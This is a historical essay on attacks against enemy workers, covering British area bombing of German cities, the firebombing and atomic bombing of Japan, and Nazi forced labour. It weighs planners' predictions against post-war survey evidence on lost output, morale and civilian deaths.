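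The next stage would be a hearing to confirm the charges. In August, 21 months after the warrants, Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026) found no sign that the prosecutors intended to ask for one. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his post in July over findings of sexual misconduct, which he denied, and his two deputies were running the office. The United States has imposed sanctions on most of the court's leaders and, according to JNS, extended them to the court itself in October 2026. In September Netanyahu flew to New York through the airspace of Greece, Italy and France. All three have a duty to arrest him, but none tried to stop him.

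## Bombing German workers' homes, 1942 to 1945

From February 1942 the RAF tried to wear Germany down by destroying the parts of its cities where industrial workers lived. British planners expected people who had lost their homes to miss work, and hoped that enough of them would eventually turn against the war. The raids killed several hundred thousand civilians and left millions homeless. They also reduced German output, but by much less than planners had predicted, and mostly in consumer goods.

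### From factories to the streets around them

In July 1941 the Air Ministry still wanted Bomber Command, the RAF's long-range force, to hit nine railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. The ministry chose targets close to industrial districts so that the raids would also frighten the people who worked there. The plan assumed that crews could bomb by moonlight with an average error of 600 yards.

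David Bensusan-Butt, an official in the War Cabinet secretariat, tested that assumption in August. He compared more than 600 photographs taken by night bombers in June and July with their crews' reports. Of the crews that claimed to have attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was one in ten over the Ruhr and one in fifteen on moonless nights. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 75 square miles, so many of the crews Butt counted as successful had bombed fields.

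Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, did not believe the Butt Report because he thought such inaccurate crews could not have caused the damage he knew about. Another officer suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their worst crews. Post-war studies supported the report, finding that 49% of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 landed in open country.

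Crews who could not find a factory might still find a city, and the Air Staff had begun to calculate how many bombs it would take to destroy one. It based its calculations on the raid on Coventry of 14 November 1940, in which the Germans dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. An "index of activity", which combined physical damage with absence from work, fell by 63% the next morning and took 35 days to recover. The planners assumed that each new raid within those 35 days would push the index lower. They asked for 4,000 heavy bombers, which they calculated could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that such a force could win the war in six months, but Bomber Command never reached half that size.

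On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, its primary object. The first targets were Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne, because they lay within range of Gee, a new radio navigation aid that the Air Staff expected the Germans to jam within six months. The target list mentioned the industry that made each town important. Portal worried that this might mislead someone, so the next day he wrote that crews should aim at the built-up areas, "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". Trenchard had defended workers' fear as a by-product of lawful attacks on their factories, but that defence did not cover attacks aimed at built-up areas.

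### Cherwell's arithmetic

The new policy soon needed defending, because the navy wanted long-range bombers for the war against German submarines and members of Parliament were asking what two years of bombing had achieved. On 30 March Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a one-page calculation, in four steps, of what bombing homes could do.

1. A bomber would fly about 14 missions before the Germans shot it down or it crashed. At three tons a mission, it would drop about 40 tons in its life.
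2. In Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere, each ton of German bombs that fell on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless. One British bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 Germans homeless.
3. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on built-up areas, those areas would receive 200,000 tons.
4. About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

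At 100 to 200 people made homeless per ton, 200,000 tons of bombs would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. The low figure is nearly the whole population of the 58 towns, and the high figure is almost twice that population. Cherwell concluded that most of these townspeople, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes. He wrote that people seemed to mind this more than the death of friends or even relatives, and he had little doubt that it would break their spirit.

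Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had long advised the government on air defence, checked the figures. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000. He pointed out that if each flew its 14 missions by the middle of 1943, all would be lost by then and Bomber Command would be no bigger than before. He therefore halved the tonnage. Gee had a short range and would soon stop working, so he thought a quarter of the bombs might hit a town, rather than the half Cherwell had assumed. That left 50,000 tons, which at Cherwell's rate would make 5 to 10 million people homeless, or between a quarter and a half of the people in the 58 towns.

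Tizard accepted that bombing workers' homes would do great damage, but objected that it would not be decisive by 1943 and that Britain might meanwhile lose the war at sea for lack of aircraft. Patrick Blackett, the physicist in charge of the navy's operational research, thought Cherwell's estimate was too high by 600%. Cherwell answered that he had used round numbers to save Churchill from doing arithmetic, and that the effect would be catastrophic even if Tizard was right. The government asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, to look into the dispute, but his report was so vague that both sides could quote it. Churchill had far more confidence in Cherwell than in Tizard, and the bombing continued.

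Cherwell also assumed that the fortieth ton of bombs would make as many people homeless as the first, although bombing houses already in ruins makes nobody homeless. His evidence about morale was no stronger. J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, the scientists whose team had supplied the figures for Birmingham and Hull, finished their own report nine days after his minute. They found that the raids had made people anxious but had caused no mass antisocial behaviour and had no measurable effect on the health of either town.

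From the start, bombs dropped on Germany made far fewer people homeless per ton than Cherwell had estimated. Two nights before he wrote, 234 aircraft had set out for Lübeck with about 300 tons of bombs. The moon was nearly full, the defences were light and the old town burned easily, yet the raid made only about 15,000 people homeless, or 50 per ton. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), the Allies dropped 1,360,000 tons of bombs within Germany's borders during the war. The United States War Department's *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey* (1945) puts the number of Germans made homeless at 7.5 million, which is between five and six per ton. The comparison is unfair to Cherwell, because many of the bombs were meant for oil plants, railways and airfields. But even if only a third had been aimed at towns, the rate would have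 been about 17 per ton. Three years of bombing made about a third as many people homeless as Cherwell had expected from the bombers of the next fifteen months.

### Hamburg and the return to work

The raids on Hamburg between 24 July and 3 August 1943 came closest to what Cherwell had imagined. On the night of 27 July, so many fires started at once in crowded districts that they merged into a firestorm, which sucked in air and carried burning timber into streets that the bombs had missed. Thousands of people suffocated or burned to death in their shelters. The authorities reported about 43,000 deaths from the raids, and later estimates are somewhat lower. Nearly a million people fled the city. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled telling Hitler that similar attacks on six more cities would stop German arms production altogether, to which Hitler replied that Speer would put things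 right.

Hamburg lost about 1.8 months of its normal output. Five months after the raids it was producing at about 80% of its former level. This was a quick recovery for a city that had lost so many of its people and houses, but it was never complete.

Workers returned for several reasons. Heavy machinery usually survived unless a large bomb hit it directly or a fire burned out of control, so a factory without a roof could often restart almost at once. The Nazi Party handed out clothes, money and food tickets, and sent convoys that could cook up to 30,000 meals a day. The authorities also distributed some longer-term relief through factories, so workers had to return to their jobs to collect their ration documents. Many workers slept in cellars, barracks or nearby villages.

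The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the American survey's study of the German economy, described another reason in his memoir *A Life in Our Times* (1981). The fires had destroyed the shops, banks and restaurants of central Hamburg, while the big war plants stood on the outskirts. Waiters and clerks who had lost their jobs went to the plants to look for work and the ration cards that came with it. By his account, the raids gave the arms industry some of the workers Speer had been trying to move out of less essential jobs.

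Absence from work was nevertheless a problem. Speer told party leaders in October 1943 that in some cities only 20% to 30% of the workforce was back eight days after a raid. The state punished people who stayed away, including 2,267 in Berlin in December 1944, more than half of them foreigners. Foreign workers had particular reason to fear the raids, since officials often shut them out of public shelters.

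Production losses in the Ruhr towns that Bomber Command attacked in the spring and summer of 1943 depended heavily on where the bombs fell. Two raids on Wuppertal killed more than 5,200 people, and the town lost about two months of production. Krefeld lost nearly 40% of its housing in a single raid and also lost about two months of production. In Düsseldorf, the raids devastated the centre but did little damage to the factories on the edge of town, and the American investigators estimated the loss at about 10% of production for six months.

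Production in Solingen suffered before the town itself had been bombed, because many of its workers lived in Wuppertal and Remscheid and had lost their homes. This is close to a test of the housing theory on its own. Destroying houses could slow production in undamaged factories, though Cherwell was wrong about how much and for how long.

### How much output Germany lost

During the war, a unit of the British Ministry of Home Security called R.E.8 measured the ruins in aerial photographs and estimated how many working hours had been lost. It added the hours lost through damage to factories, workers staying away, and cuts in gas, water and electricity, then compared the total with the hours that the town normally worked. R.E.8 based its estimates on British towns that the Germans had bombed in 1940 and 1941, so it assumed that German workers whose homes were destroyed would stay away from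 work for as long as British workers had. It concluded that bombing had reduced Germany's total output by 9% between March and December 1943.

Commanders preferred higher estimates of the damage. Bomber Command's staff estimated that 29 towns had lost 36% of their industrial output in ten months of 1943. Its commander, Sir Arthur Harris, claimed that 19 towns were "virtually destroyed".

After the war the Allies could use German records. Britain set up the British Bombing Survey Unit in June 1945, with Zuckerman as its scientific director, to assess how the air offensive had affected transport, oil and the economy, as the University of East Anglia's *British Bombing Survey Unit*, a guide to his papers, explains. The unit estimated losses of output from area bombing for each half-year. These are the figures it preferred:

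| Period | All output lost | Arms output lost |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 1943 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| July to December 1943 | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| January to June 1944 | 4.4% | 1.0% |

The unit left out the firms that processed iron and steel. Including them raises the loss for the second half of 1943 to 10.5% of all output and 6.9% of arms output.

The American survey was much larger. ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists its detailed studies of seven bombed cities and a brief one of nine others. Using a different method from R.E.8, the survey estimated that Germany lost 9% of its total output in 1943 and 17% in 1944, mostly in the second half of that year. It could not separate arms from other goods in its study of area bombing, but in its general report it accepted a loss of about 5% for arms in 1943 and early 1944.

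These estimates agree fairly well on total output, although some of the agreement is luck. R.E.8 and the Americans both found that Krefeld lost two months of production, but they started from very different figures, and their errors seem to have cancelled out.

All the post-war estimates imply that arms production suffered less than the rest of the economy, which British analysts had not expected. The 58 towns on the target list contained only 41% of German industry. The rest was in smaller towns or the countryside, and its share grew as firms moved factories away from the raids. Within the big towns, war plants were usually in the districts that suffered least. Germany could also let civilian production fall. When a clothing factory burned down, its workers could move to an arms plant while civilians made do with the clothes they had. British analysts knew that consumer goods were short,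 but thought Germany would have to take labour from arms production to make more.

Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), argues that post-war accounts greatly underestimated the effect of the Ruhr raids of 1943. German arms output had grown by an average of 5.5% a month since February 1942, but it stopped growing from May 1943 until February 1944. Tooze blames the raids, which reduced steel production by about 200,000 tons in the second quarter of 1943, when planners had been counting on an increase. Factories across Germany then ran short of castings, forgings and other parts. In his words, Bomber Command had "stopped Speer's armaments miracle in its tracks". He thinks Bomber Command made a serious mistake by turning from the Ruhr to Berlin in autumn 1943.

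Tooze and the survey teams were partly measuring different things. The surveys estimated how much the damage had reduced output, while Tooze asks what would have happened if growth had continued. At 5.5% a month for nine months, output would have risen by about 60%, so a plateau could mean a large loss. But nobody knows how long such growth could have lasted without the bombing. Speer had made the easiest improvements first, and by 1943 labour and steel were both scarce.

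The German evidence is mixed. Speer was alarmed enough to set up a special staff for the Ruhr and to bring in men who were building coastal defences in France. But the armed forces' economic sections judged in two reports that the damage to heavy industry was not serious, and they were more worried about a possible attack on plants making nitrogen, explosives and aviation fuel. Tooze's argument is strongest for the Ruhr, where the bombs hit coal, steel and parts that every arms factory needed. It gives less support to bombing workers' houses in towns without that kind of industry.

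Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) stresses the production that bombing prevented. It reports that Speer's officials calculated in January 1945 that bombing had left Germany with 35% fewer tanks, 31% fewer aircraft and 42% fewer lorries than it had planned to build in 1944. Comparing output with plans tends to exaggerate losses, since ministries often plan for more than they can make, and these figures include the effects of American attacks on particular industries. Overy also gives examples of absence from work, such as the Ford plant in Cologne, where on average a quarter of the workforce was absent in 1944. By *The Bombing War* (2013), he had come to judge the European bombing campaigns relative failures in their own terms, and city bombing a crude and wasteful way to weaken an economy.

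### Morale and resistance

In September 1943, shortly after the bombing of Hamburg, British intelligence chiefs compared Germany's condition to that of late summer 1918, when it had been close to defeat. They suggested that the German people might decide before the end of the year that continuing the war was worse than losing it. Much of their evidence came from German newspapers and speeches urging people to hold firm. R.E.8 had already found that such appeals were weak evidence of failing morale. It compared local newspapers with records of absence from work in four British towns after heavy raids, and found the newspapers full of similar appeals, although morale had slipped in only one town.

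After the war, the Morale Division of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied whether bombing had made Germans less willing and less able to support the war. It relied mostly on interviews with about 3,700 German civilians in the summer of 1945. Many described fear, exhaustion and a loss of faith in victory. Morale was not much lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns hit by far fewer bombs, so additional raids seem to have had less and less effect. The interviews may overstate the loss of morale, because Germans talking to officials of an occupying army had good reason to say that they had stopped believing in Hitler. But the investigators also found that these discouraged people had mostly kept working, partly because the police state left them little choice.

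Overy adds that bombing made people depend more on the state, because the party and the local authorities gave them food, blankets and somewhere to sleep. Quarrelling with the people who handed out ration cards was risky for someone who had just lost a home.

Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2021) found more political effect in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, which uses data on more than 900 German towns and cities and measures opposition by the number of treason trials. The Allies may have chosen to bomb towns that were already different, so the economists used differences in bombing caused by the weather, which had no obvious reason to affect politics. Towns that were bombed more because of the weather had more treason cases afterwards, especially where BBC radio reception was good. Fighter pilots also did worse in combat after raids on their home towns.

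This is better evidence than interviews that bombing turned some Germans against the regime. But the number of treason trials also depended on how hard the police looked, and resisters were such a tiny part of the population that their number could rise while nearly everyone else kept going to work. Bombing had the opposite political effect in Vietnam. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) compared hamlets that narrowly qualified for American bombing with others that narrowly did not, and found that bombing strengthened the communist insurgents. Vietnamese villagers could join or help the insurgents, whereas German workers who hated the regime had no other side to defect to.

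### Oil, railways and the shortage of workers

From May 1944 American bombers, and later British ones, attacked the plants that made synthetic oil from coal. Output fell from about 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. Production of aviation fuel fell even faster, so Germany had thousands of new fighters it could not fly. Heavy attacks on the railways followed in the autumn, and the number of wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in mid-August 1944 to 214,000 by early March 1945. Coal piled up at the Ruhr mines while factories elsewhere closed for lack of it.

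The British unit concluded that the collapse of transport did most to bring down the German economy and that area bombing contributed relatively little. Zuckerman was not neutral, since he had argued for bombing railways before the Normandy landings. Raids on cities also contributed to the collapse of transport, because many railway yards were in cities. But these points do not easily account for the difference in scale between the effects of area bombing and the oil attacks. Area bombing cut arms production by a few per cent at a time, and the army received more weapons in mid-1944 than ever before. The oil attacks removed almost all of one product within five months.

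Germany could replace lost workers more easily than lost oil. Although it was short of labour throughout the war, for a long time it could make up for workers who were killed or driven from their homes by moving people out of consumer industries, bringing in foreigners and making the remaining workers stay longer. It had no comparable reserve of aviation fuel.

The American survey also estimated that bombing kept between 4.3 and 5.45 million workers from other jobs in 1944. Only 250,000 were dead or injured. Unproductive labour accounted for 1.5 to 2 million, and about another million were making civilian goods to replace those the raids had destroyed. Construction took up to 1.2 million, and air defence on the ground took 800,000. If these rough figures are right, casualties made up about 5% of the total, and bombing took away much more labour by diverting workers to other tasks.

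In 1942 Tizard already thought the main benefit of bombing Germany was that it tied up men and guns in defence, and that a much smaller offensive could do the same. According to the survey, even this diversion probably had little effect on arms production before 1944, because Germany could still replace the workers. Late that year the diversion stopped mattering because damage to industry had left plants unable to use the labour they had.

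Skilled workers were harder to replace than labourers, and Speer had to release some armaments workers for repairs. Area bombing was badly suited to targeting skilled workers because it could not single out the streets where they lived. In August 1943, however, the RAF deliberately bombed the housing of the rocket engineers at Peenemünde.

The Allies also lost many airmen attacking workers this way. The United States War Department counted 79,265 American and 79,281 British airmen lost in the air war in Europe, and estimated that bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians. The Allies lost roughly one airman for every two civilians they killed. Many of those airmen died on other kinds of mission, but losses on this scale do not fit the quick collapse that Douhet had predicted. Most German workers kept working until the factories ran out of fuel and parts or Allied soldiers arrived.

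## Firebombing Japan and its home workshops, 1945

In 1945 American B-29 bombers destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of 66 Japanese cities, mostly with incendiary bombs. Airmen who defended these raids argued that Japan made much of its war equipment in workers' homes. Families supposedly drilled and assembled parts there for the big factories, so burning a district of wooden houses counted as attacking a factory. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the B-29s, wrote in his memoirs that a drill press stuck up through the wreckage of every home.

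The home-workshop argument challenges Walzer's distinction between a munitions worker's factory and her home, because in this case the home was also the factory. The distinction still has some force, since the biggest fire raids came at night, when most people were in bed and children were asleep in the same houses. The argument also depends on how much the workshops were making by 1945 and whether the big plants still needed their output.

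### The Tokyo raid of 9 to 10 March

The B-29s began bombing Japan from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. At first they attacked aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target areas. That month General Arnold rejected a suggestion to bomb the Imperial Palace, replying that the existing policy of "bombing factories, docks, etc." was sound. But *Perdition*, an article in the Asia-Pacific Journal about the firebombing of Tokyo, shows that his planners were already preparing fire raids on Tokyo and five other cities for the spring, when the winds would spread the flames. So the poor results of precision bombing cannot be the only reason for the switch to firebombing.

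On the night of 9 March, 279 American bombers dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo from an average height of about 7,000 feet. They aimed at some of the most crowded districts and burned 15 square miles. The Americans lost 14 aircraft. Most estimates put the dead at between 90,000 and 100,000, and more than a million people lost their homes. The raid made about 600 people homeless per ton of bombs, at least three times the rate Lord Cherwell had predicted for Germany.

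Within ten days the B-29s had also burned parts of Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. By the end of the war they had dropped 104,000 tons on cities, about 70% of their total tonnage against Japan. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey judged the physical destruction roughly equal to Germany's, although the Allies had dropped only about an eighth as many bombs on Japan.

Japan had few means of protecting the people in these districts. By the time the government took air defence seriously, in the summer of 1944, it had too little steel and concrete to build proper shelters, so it told each family to dig a hole and cover it with bamboo and earth. The authorities also pulled down 615,000 buildings to make firebreaks. The bombers dropped incendiaries on both sides of them, but the cleared strips helped people to escape.

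About 8.5 million people left the cities, roughly a quarter of their residents. The government had begun moving children, women and old people to the countryside in December 1943, and millions more fled after the fire raids began. Many of those who fled were workers or their relatives, so this migration reduced the workforce more than the deaths did.

### How much the small workshops made

Home industry had almost disappeared from Japan's war economy by 1944, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, so the claim that Japanese homes served as war workshops was out of date before the first fire raid. A weaker version was still true in some cities, where large manufacturers continued to buy parts from plants with fewer than 250 workers. Such plants accounted for half of Tokyo's industrial output, and the fires damaged them badly. Radar and radio production suffered because the Tokyo raids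 had destroyed the small factories that supplied the parts, though many of the larger plants had also been lost or were moving.

However, a plant with 200 workers has its own building. An attacker who burns it along with the surrounding streets is destroying the houses because they are nearby or because people live in them, and neither reason depends on each house having held a drill press.

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Air Attack on the City of Nagoya* (1947) contains the most direct test of the argument about workshops. Nagoya was Japan's third-largest industrial centre and made more aircraft than any other city. In 1942, workshops with fewer than ten workers made 17.5% of its output, and those with between 10 and 50 workers made another 29.4%. An American planner who had seen that these workshops made nearly half the city's output would have had good reason to think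 they were important. By 1944 the two groups together made at most 10.5%, while factories with more than 500 workers made 82.1%. The figures are approximate, but the change is far too large to be measurement error.

In May 1943 the Japanese government began to concentrate war work in large factories, which were easier to control and more efficient. A worker in a factory with more than 500 employees produced about 7,300 yen of goods that year, compared with 4,720 yen in the smallest shops. Officials gave the large firms priority for labour and raw materials, and many small workshops closed or merged.

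A small share of output could still matter if it included parts that the large plants could not get elsewhere, so the investigators looked for such parts. They studied the factories that local officials thought most likely to rely on small suppliers. Managers at an Aichi aircraft assembly plant told them that small factories had only helped finish components, by plating or simple machining, and said "we did not take them seriously". Mitsubishi lost several suppliers to the raids but did not run short of parts, because its own production had already fallen for other reasons.

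The interviews took place after the surrender, and managers of large firms may undervalue the people who do their finishing work, but their answers fit the production figures. The investigators concluded that small industry mattered little in Nagoya, and that any feasible attack on it would also have hit the large plants.

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Effects of Air Attack on Osaka—Kobe—Kyoto* (1947) describes Osaka's many small factories and workshops as vital subcontractors to major war plants. These shops got extra work as American submarines closed the sea routes to Tokyo and Nagoya and Osaka handled more of Japan's military supplies. The Survey's Nagoya team accepted that burning a city whose production came largely from small factories would destroy it faster and more cheaply than precision bombing. The team thought this had been true of Nagoya in 1942 and of several other cities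 as late as 1945. A planner could have honestly made this argument for Tokyo or Osaka, but the Americans burned 66 cities with B-29s without checking whether it applied to each one.

By the summer of 1945, the planners no longer needed home workshops as a reason to burn cities. In July, American bombers burned five smaller cities around Nagoya, chiefly to break the residents' will but also in the hope of destroying factories that had moved out of Nagoya. Nearly half of the five cities' inhabitants lost their homes, but investigators from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey doubted that the raids themselves did much to reduce production, which was already falling.

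### Separating the raids from the blockade

In July 1945 Japanese industry produced about 40% of its 1944 peak output. Workers lost more than 40% of their production hours that month, up from 20% in 1944, through absence, illness, air-raid alerts and enforced idleness. Nagoya's makers of vehicles and rolling stock still had 72.6% of their November workforce on the books in July, but those workers put in only 9.3% of the November hours. Managers blamed burned homes, broken local transport and the time people spent searching the countryside for food. These effects were close to what the British had expected from dehousing, although the same industry suffered even more from shortages of materials and components.

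Many factories were short of materials even when the workers came. Japan imported nearly all of its oil and bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and its steel mills needed foreign coking coal and iron ore. Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and acquired another 4.1 million. By the surrender, 8.9 million tons had been sunk or put out of action, more than half of it by submarines.

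The B-29s joined this campaign in the spring of 1945, dropping mines at night into harbours and shipping channels. They laid 12,034 mines. By then Japanese ships kept to shallow inland waters and the short routes to Korea and Manchuria, which submarines had trouble reaching but aircraft could mine. From April, mines accounted for half of all the ships sunk or damaged. They also drove ships out of the shallows into water where submarines could operate.

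The mines and submarines also cut off food, which the law still allowed. Before the war Japan imported 19% of its calories. Average daily intake fell from about 2,000 calories to 1,680 by the summer of 1945, and undernourished workers were less efficient and more often absent. As in Germany during the First World War, miners and heavy industrial workers received larger rations than everyone else. In March 1945 the government gave most of its remaining shipping to food and salt. Iron ore shipments stopped and coal shipments nearly did, which left the steel mills short.

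War production had begun to fall by November 1944, four months before the Tokyo raid. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that, even without bombing of the home islands, the loss of imports would have reduced it by 40 to 50% from its peak by August 1945. Since total industrial output fell by about 60%, the raids may have removed a further 10 to 20% of peak output. The 40 to 50% and 60% figures do not cover exactly the same goods, and the first is a judgement about what would have happened without the bombing.

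The Survey's sample of plants in 39 cities suggests a similar loss of production. By July, bomb-damaged plants were producing 27% of their peak output and undamaged plants 54%, and the whole sample averaged 35%. The investigators treated the gap between 54% and 35% as a conservative measure of the effect of air attack. It is conservative because workers from undamaged plants also lost their homes. But it covers precision attacks as well as fire raids, and in Nagoya the precision attacks did considerably more damage to production with only 29% of the bombs.

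Many of the raids destroyed things that Japan could no longer use. Air attacks destroyed 83% of its oil-refining capacity, but most refineries had run out of oil. In Nagoya, the investigators thought that all the bombing had hastened by a few months a collapse that raw material shortages would have caused anyway. Those months could matter a great deal, since people were dying every day in China and South-East Asia, but the effect was much smaller than LeMay's defenders claimed when they described the burned districts as the source of Japan's weapons.

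The Survey thought that bombing the railways would have worked better. It estimated that 650 B-29 flights carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the network at a ferry route, some tunnels and 19 bridges or other weak points, stopping coal and food from moving between regions. Another 7,800 tons a month would have kept the lines closed. The initial attack would have used a twentieth of the tonnage that fell on cities. The Survey made these estimates with hindsight, and it would still have continued burning cities at night to put pressure on the population.

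About 2% of Japanese people interviewed after the war said they had thought in June 1944 that Japan would probably lose. The share who had thought victory impossible rose from 19% in March 1945 to 68% just before the surrender, and more than half of these people blamed air attacks. Yet people kept obeying the government, and the Survey believed that most would have passively faced death if the emperor had ordered them to continue the war. Japan's rulers treated public opinion as one consideration among many.

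### "There are no civilians in Japan"

In a report circulated on 21 July 1945, an intelligence officer of the US Fifth Air Force called the whole population "a proper Military Target" and added, "THERE ARE NO CIVILIANS IN JAPAN". He based this on Japan's call-up of every man aged 15 to 60 and every woman aged 17 to 40 to help resist an invasion, not on their work in home workshops.

The historian Richard B. Frank defends the statement in the National WWII Museum's *There Are No Civilians in Japan* (2020). He thinks it was neither exaggeration nor a racist licence for extermination. The new fighters had no uniforms, so American soldiers landing on the southern island of Kyushu could not have told them from anyone else. On the island of Saipan in 1944, about 13,000 of 20,000 Japanese civilians had died, several thousand of them by suicide. American planners expected a hostile population that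 would fight or die rather than surrender.

Frank dates the call-up to March 1945. The cabinet decided that month to form citizens' volunteer corps, but their first duties were mostly work such as moving supplies and clearing bomb damage. A law in June made these age groups liable for combat service, and few of them received a modern weapon.

Frank's account explains why an infantryman might have feared every villager, but it does not justify bombing a city. By his count, the call-up covered 18 to 20 million people, a quarter of the population or slightly more. Nearly everyone else was too young, too old or, in the case of many women, outside the age limits, yet the officer called them targets too. The decree also came too late to explain the fire raids, since Tokyo burned before the volunteer corps existed and the attacks on the largest cities were over by mid-June. Still, a government that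 drafts its people this way puts them in greater danger, because it gives the enemy an excuse to stop distinguishing those drafted from everyone else.

### The ideal target for an atomic bomb

The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic weapons, discussed targets on 31 May 1945. Its chairman, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, concluded that the United States could not warn the Japanese and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, suggested that the best target would be a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed.

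In that description, the plant allowed the committee to call the target military, and the houses supplied the people it wanted to impress. Spaight had at least deplored the loss of homes around a factory, but the committee considered such homes part of what made a target desirable. This reasoning did not require anyone at the meeting to claim that workers made weapons in their homes.

Hiroshima's large factories stood on the edge of the city, and the crew aimed the atomic bomb at a bridge near the centre. The bomb destroyed all the small factories there. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it killed 60,000 to 70,000 people, but later estimates are much higher. The large plants, which made 74% of the city's industrial output, were almost undamaged, and 94% of their workers were unhurt. The Survey estimated that these plants could have resumed nearly normal production within 30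 days.

Nagasaki was closer to the kind of target the committee wanted, although the crew bombed it only because smoke and cloud hid their first target, the arsenal city of Kokura. Mitsubishi's large plants produced 96% of Nagasaki's industrial output. The bomb destroyed 58% of the value of Mitsubishi's arms plant and 78% of the value of its steel works and, by the same early count, left about 40,000 people dead or missing. The Survey estimated that the arms plant would have needed 15 months to recover most of its capacity. But all of Mitsubishi's plants in the city had been running at a fraction of their capacity before the attack because they lacked raw materials.

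## Forced labour in Germany: capturing a workforce instead of destroying it

Attackers used blockades and bombing to weaken workers their armies could not reach. An army that occupied the places where workers lived could instead put them to work for its own side. The historian Ulrich Herbert calls Germany's use of foreigners between 1939 and 1945 the largest use of foreign forced labour since slavery ended in the nineteenth century. In *Forced Laborers in the Third Reich*, he argues that German farming and industry would have collapsed by 1942 without it. This is uncertain, because Germany could have drafted more of its own women, but by 1944 about a quarter of the people working in the country were foreigners.

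### How Germany took the workers

Germany was short of about 1.2 million workers before the war began. Nazi leaders did not want to conscript women, which had caused discontent in the First World War, or to have millions of foreigners living among Germans. They chose foreign workers because they expected the police to control them. By May 1940 Germany had brought in more than a million Polish workers, and after defeating France that summer it added slightly more than a million French prisoners of war. Most of them worked on farms. The total reached nearly three million in the spring of 1941, and the government held it there because it expected German soldiers to return to their factories after a short war.

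The German army's defeat outside Moscow that winter meant the soldiers would not be coming home. The army also began drafting men from arms plants. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, the Nazi Party's leader in Thuringia, in charge of finding replacements.

The economic historian Mark Spoerer (2010), in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, describes four methods of recruitment, which often overlapped. Recruiters began by promising good wages, and sent drummers into villages on Sundays, when people gathered for church. When too few volunteered, the occupation authorities made it harder to stay at home by closing local firms or cutting off their supplies, and by reducing the food coupons of families whose members did not register for work. They then called up whole age groups through local officials. Finally, they seized people by force.

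France's Vichy government introduced compulsory labour service in February 1943, and more than 600,000 French workers went to Germany under it. At first the government could exempt farmers, policemen and men with families. Many young men hid to avoid the call-up, and some joined the resistance. In Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, German forces raided villages, cafés and cinemas and took anyone who could not prove they had a job. A local job could therefore protect someone from deportation, though Sauckel's staff also took workers from local factories.

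Between April and December 1942 the Germans deported about 1.3 million Soviet civilians, half of them women. Their average age was about twenty. At that rate, Sauckel gained 250,000 workers in under two months. The American bombing survey counted the same number of people dead or injured in Germany in all of 1944.

Deportation also denied workers to the enemy. When the German army retreated, it drove local people west with it so that they could not work or fight for the Soviet Union. In 1944 the Germans deported 77,281 people as labourers from one section of the eastern front, and nearly one in seven of them was under fifteen.

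In the summer of 1944 Germany had 7.6 million foreign workers, of whom 5.7 million were civilians and the rest prisoners of war. The largest groups came from the Soviet Union (about 2.8 million), Poland (1.7 million) and France (1.3 million). Herbert puts foreigners at 26.5% of everyone employed, while the National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe* gives one-fifth of the labour force. Nearly half of the foreign workers were in farming and about 40% in industry.

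Many more people passed through the system than were in it at any one time. *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime* (Spoerer, 2002) estimates that 13.5 million foreigners worked in Germany during the war, 80 to 90% of them by force. *Forced laborers*, a page by nsdoku, the Munich documentation centre on Nazism, divides a similar total into about 8.5 million civilians, 4.6 million prisoners of war and 1.7 million concentration camp prisoners. These groups add up to more than 13.5 million because some people moved between them. The centre's estimate rises to about 25 million when it includes people who worked for the Germans in occupied countries.

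### What captured workers produced

Guarding these people took less effort than the German police had feared. In early 1942 guards and barbed wire surrounded the first camps for Soviet civilians, but within months the authorities found they did not need to watch the workers directly. The workers' homes were either under German occupation or on the other side of the front. Many of those who ran away were only looking for a better job in Germany. After the war, a former police official estimated that foreigners had committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year, very few for a workforce of several million, though he could count only the sabotage that the police noticed.

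Starvation made it harder to get much work out of people. At the end of 1942 about one in six Soviet miners in Germany was unfit for work, and the others produced on average 37% as much as German miners. A mine would have needed about three Soviet miners, counting those unfit for work, to match the output of one German. After the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, the authorities linked rations to performance and trained more Soviet workers, and output improved significantly.

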